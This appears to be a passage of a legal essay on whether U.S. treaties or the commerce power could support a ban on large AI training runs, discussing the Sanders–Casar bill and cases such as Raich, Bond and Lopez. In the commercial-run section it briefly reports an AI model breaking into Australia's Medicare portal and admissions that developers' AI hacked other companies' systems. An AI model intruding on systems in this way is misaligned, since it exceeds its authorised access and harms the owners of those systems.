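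That sentence is wrong on Scalia's view. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh joined Barrett's opinion, so a government lawyer would quote it. But the Court didn't need the sentence to decide the case, because the Act does not carry out any particular treaty. UNC School of Government's *Haaland v. Brackeen, 599 U.S. 255 (2023)* records that Thomas and Alito each dissented.

### A domestic ban: the Sanders–Casar bill

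Congress may not need a treaty to restrict frontier AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, would ban the most advanced private systems by ordinary statute.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describes a permanent ban on systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and on systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty."

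The bill would also pause work on less powerful systems. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained on at least 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in the examples of Design A. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and clear rules, after which developers would need a charter from the department.

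Another part of the bill would apply regardless of compute. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), it would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, even for internal use. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models already have. Criminal penalties would cover both reckless and intentional violations.

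The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the new department would have to work with the State Department on them. But the American ban would not depend on other countries adopting their own. Casar said some people, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

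Congress could meet that objection without a treaty by passing a ban that took effect only when the President certified that China had adopted matching limits. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law of this kind, which told the President to end duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and other goods from countries whose own duties he found unreasonable. An informal understanding with China plus a conditional statute could therefore achieve much of what Design A would.

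The more immediate problem is political. Cappelletti (2026) reports that Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder AI rules.

### A commercial run

Congress would have to rely mainly on its power over interstate and foreign commerce. In *Lopez*, the 1995 case on guns near schools, the Court divided that power into three parts: the channels of commerce, such as highways; the people and things that move in commerce; and activities that substantially affect it. A ban on training would mostly depend on the third.

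Suppose a company spends a billion dollars on a training run in Texas, using chips bought from abroad, and sells the finished model to customers in every state. Its best argument against regulation under the commerce power is that training is production, which happens before commerce begins. The Court accepted a similar argument in *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, the 1918 child labor case, but overruled that decision in *United States v. Darby* (1941), when it upheld federal wage and hour rules for a Georgia lumber company. The company would need the Court to return to the position it gave up in *Darby*.

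The company might say that its run is different because it never means to sell the model. The model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was one such experiment. But companies run these experiments to improve the products they do sell, and the experiments can affect other businesses directly. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. Congress would want to put facts like these in its findings.

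*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the case on President Obama's health care law, is little help to the company. Five justices concluded that Congress can't use the commerce power to make people buy health insurance, because there must already be commerce to regulate. (The Court upheld the requirement as a tax.) A ban makes companies stop doing something, so this objection does not apply. It might apply to a law carrying out Design B, the consortium monopoly, if the law ordered owners of idle chips to rent them to the consortium.

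Even some people who want lighter regulation treat training as interstate commerce. The policy writer Dean W. Ball drafted a statute to replace many state AI laws with national rules, and one of its findings is that state rules on how developers train models burden interstate commerce. Companies that support such a law would find it awkward to argue later that Congress cannot regulate training. A judge would notice the tension, although the two positions are not strictly inconsistent, since a state law can burden a company's sales even if its training is local.

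### A university run

A university's run is a closer case. Suppose a university uses 2×10^24 FLOP to train a weather model on its own supercomputer and gives the model away. Design A would make the run illegal, even though the university sells nothing and the model poses no threat.

The university would rely on *United States v. Morrison* (2000), which struck down the right of victims of gender-motivated violence to sue their attackers in federal court. Congress had collected a great deal of evidence that such violence costs the economy money, but the Court held that this was not enough, because the violence itself was not economic and Congress could have used the same reasoning to regulate any crime.

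But training a large model looks much more economic than an assault does. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court defined "economics" as the production, distribution and consumption of commodities, and companies buy and sell weather models. A free model can take customers from a paid one, much as the wheat that Roscoe Filburn grew for his own farm reduced the amount he needed to buy. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Court upheld a penalty on Filburn's extra wheat because many farmers doing the same would affect the price. The university's nonprofit status wouldn't put its training beyond the commerce power. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), a tax case about a summer camp in Maine, the Court treated a nonprofit's services as commerce.

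Congress could also make a ban a condition of the federal research money that most universities accept. *NFIB* limits this, because seven justices held that Congress could not force a state to join a new program by threatening to take away all its Medicaid funding. A condition on computing grants would be much milder.

### A hobbyist's run

Design A would rarely affect a hobbyist, because eight H100 chips would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A hobbyist would have a real case only under Design C, which also bans small runs, or under a ban on possessing systems with certain traits, such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

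The government would start with *Raich*. Diane Monson grew six marijuana plants for her own medical use, as California law allowed, and federal agents destroyed them. The Court ruled against her 6–3, holding that Congress needed only a rational basis for thinking that homegrown marijuana, taken together, would undermine its control of the national market. The Ninth Circuit had overturned Robert Stewart's conviction for possessing machine guns he built himself, but after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider, it applied *Raich* and upheld the conviction in 2006.

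The hobbyist could answer that homegrown marijuana is a substitute for what dealers sell, whereas nobody would buy a birdsong model in place of a frontier system. The government would then argue that a total ban is easier to verify. A court could well accept that as a rational basis, even though the comparison with chemical weapons suggests that the argument is weak on engineering grounds.

*Raich* may therefore let Congress ban a student's training run that a treaty probably could not cover under Alito's test. Under *Raich*, judges do not exempt one person's trivial conduct if Congress may regulate the whole class, whereas Alito was willing to separate a treaty's central applications from its marginal ones.

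*Raich* may not last, though. Thomas dissented in that case, and in 2021 he wrote that the federal ban on local marijuana may no longer be necessary or proper, since the government had largely stopped enforcing it. He has also argued since *Lopez* that "commerce" means buying, selling and transporting goods, not making them. A judge who agreed with him could find even the billion-dollar run beyond the commerce power.

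### When the treaty question would decide a case

Most challenges to Design A would come from companies with large commercial runs, and the government could answer them under the commerce power without defending the treaty. A statute that names only the treaty as its source of power can still be valid under another, because courts look at the powers Congress has, not the ones it mentions. But the government would have to raise the commerce power itself, because judges rarely make an argument that the government's lawyers have abandoned. In *Bond*, the U.S. Supreme Court left the commerce power aside because the US attorney, as Dodge writes, "somehow managed to waive" it.

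The 2025 bill described in Legisletter's *S. 2938* would bar companies from deploying advanced AI "in interstate or foreign commerce" until they complied with a federal testing program. An explicit link to commerce helps a law survive *Lopez*, where the Court noted that the gun ban had none. But the bill's wording would not work for Design A, because a company that trained a system without deploying it would not break the law.

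The treaty question would matter most for work that is not commercial, and the research limits in Design C are the clearest example. A mathematician who works out a cheaper way to train models, but has no employer in the industry and nothing to sell, is not producing a commodity in any ordinary sense. If the commerce power did not cover this work, the government would have to show that the treaty could address it and that the treaty gave Congress the power to regulate it. The government could lose on the first point under Thomas's or Alito's test, and on the second under Scalia's.

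A self-executing treaty would raise the question more directly. Suppose the President and 67 senators wanted a ban but the House did not. They could write a treaty that made large training runs unlawful as soon as it took effect and required federal courts to stop them by injunction. Such a treaty might work without criminal penalties or new spending, although no court has approved one like it. The commerce power would not support it, because that power belongs to Congress and the House would not have voted. Its validity would therefore depend only on whether its subject was a proper one for a treaty. The company couldn't rely on Scalia's argument, since no statute would be involved, but it could rely on Thomas's.

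A treaty that needed an implementing statute but never got one would usually not be challenged in court, because no company would have to obey it. The exception is when an existing law refers to treaties. For example, Congress might already have authorized an agency to restrict training "as required by any treaty in force," much as the Controlled Substances Act does for drugs. If the agency later enforced Design A under that law, a company could argue that the treaty was invalid, so it required nothing and the agency had no authority to act. Congress's power to pass its own ban would not defeat this argument, because Congress had not passed one.

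### How a challenge would reach the Supreme Court

A company could break the law and raise its objections as a defense, as Bond did. But executives facing a possible 20-year sentence would more likely sue before starting the run. Federal courts allow such suits when the plaintiff plans to do something the law prohibits and faces a credible threat of prosecution.

An AI company could argue that the implementing statute invades the states' powers without waiting for Texas to sue. In Bond's first appeal, the Third Circuit held, as the government had urged, that a private person could not challenge a federal law on that ground. The government then changed its position, and in 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that an individual can, in a proper case, object to government action that exceeds "the authority that federalism defines."

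Texas might sue anyway, as Missouri did over migratory birds, but a state can't raise every objection. In *Haaland*, the Court decided the challenge to Congress's power but held that no party, including Texas, had standing to argue that the Act discriminated by race or gave away Congress's lawmaking power. If a foreign technical body lowered the compute cap under Design A, the best plaintiff to argue that Congress had given away its lawmaking power would be a company whose planned training run had been legal under the old cap.

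A company might ask the court to strike down the whole treaty or only its application to one project, such as a weather model. The narrower request would be more likely to succeed, since Bond won without having to show that the Chemical Weapons Convention was invalid. A company building a frontier system couldn't rely on the narrower request, because Design A is meant to stop its training run.

Five of the nine justices who decided *Bond* in 2014 remain on the Court: Roberts, Thomas, Alito, Sotomayor and Kagan. Gorsuch, Kavanaugh, Barrett and Jackson have replaced Scalia, Kennedy, Ginsburg and Breyer, respectively.

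Among the current justices, only Thomas and Alito have endorsed a limit on what treaties may address, so a majority for such a limit would need three more votes. Roberts, Sotomayor and Kagan avoided the question in 2014. The four newer justices have not ruled on it, since *Haaland* concerned Congress's power and not the subjects of treaties. Scalia's argument about Congress's power has even less support. Thomas is the only current justice who accepted it, and Alito declined to join it.

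Justices Alito and Thomas are both in their late seventies. ABC News' *Justice Samuel Alito confirms he's staying on the Supreme Court* (2026) reported in August that Alito would serve another term, and Fiallo's *SCOTUS Justices Rebuff Desperate MAGA Pleas* (2026) reported in November that neither justice had given in to calls from the right to step down. Governments have not begun to negotiate a cap on private AI training, so both justices could leave the Court before it heard a case about one.
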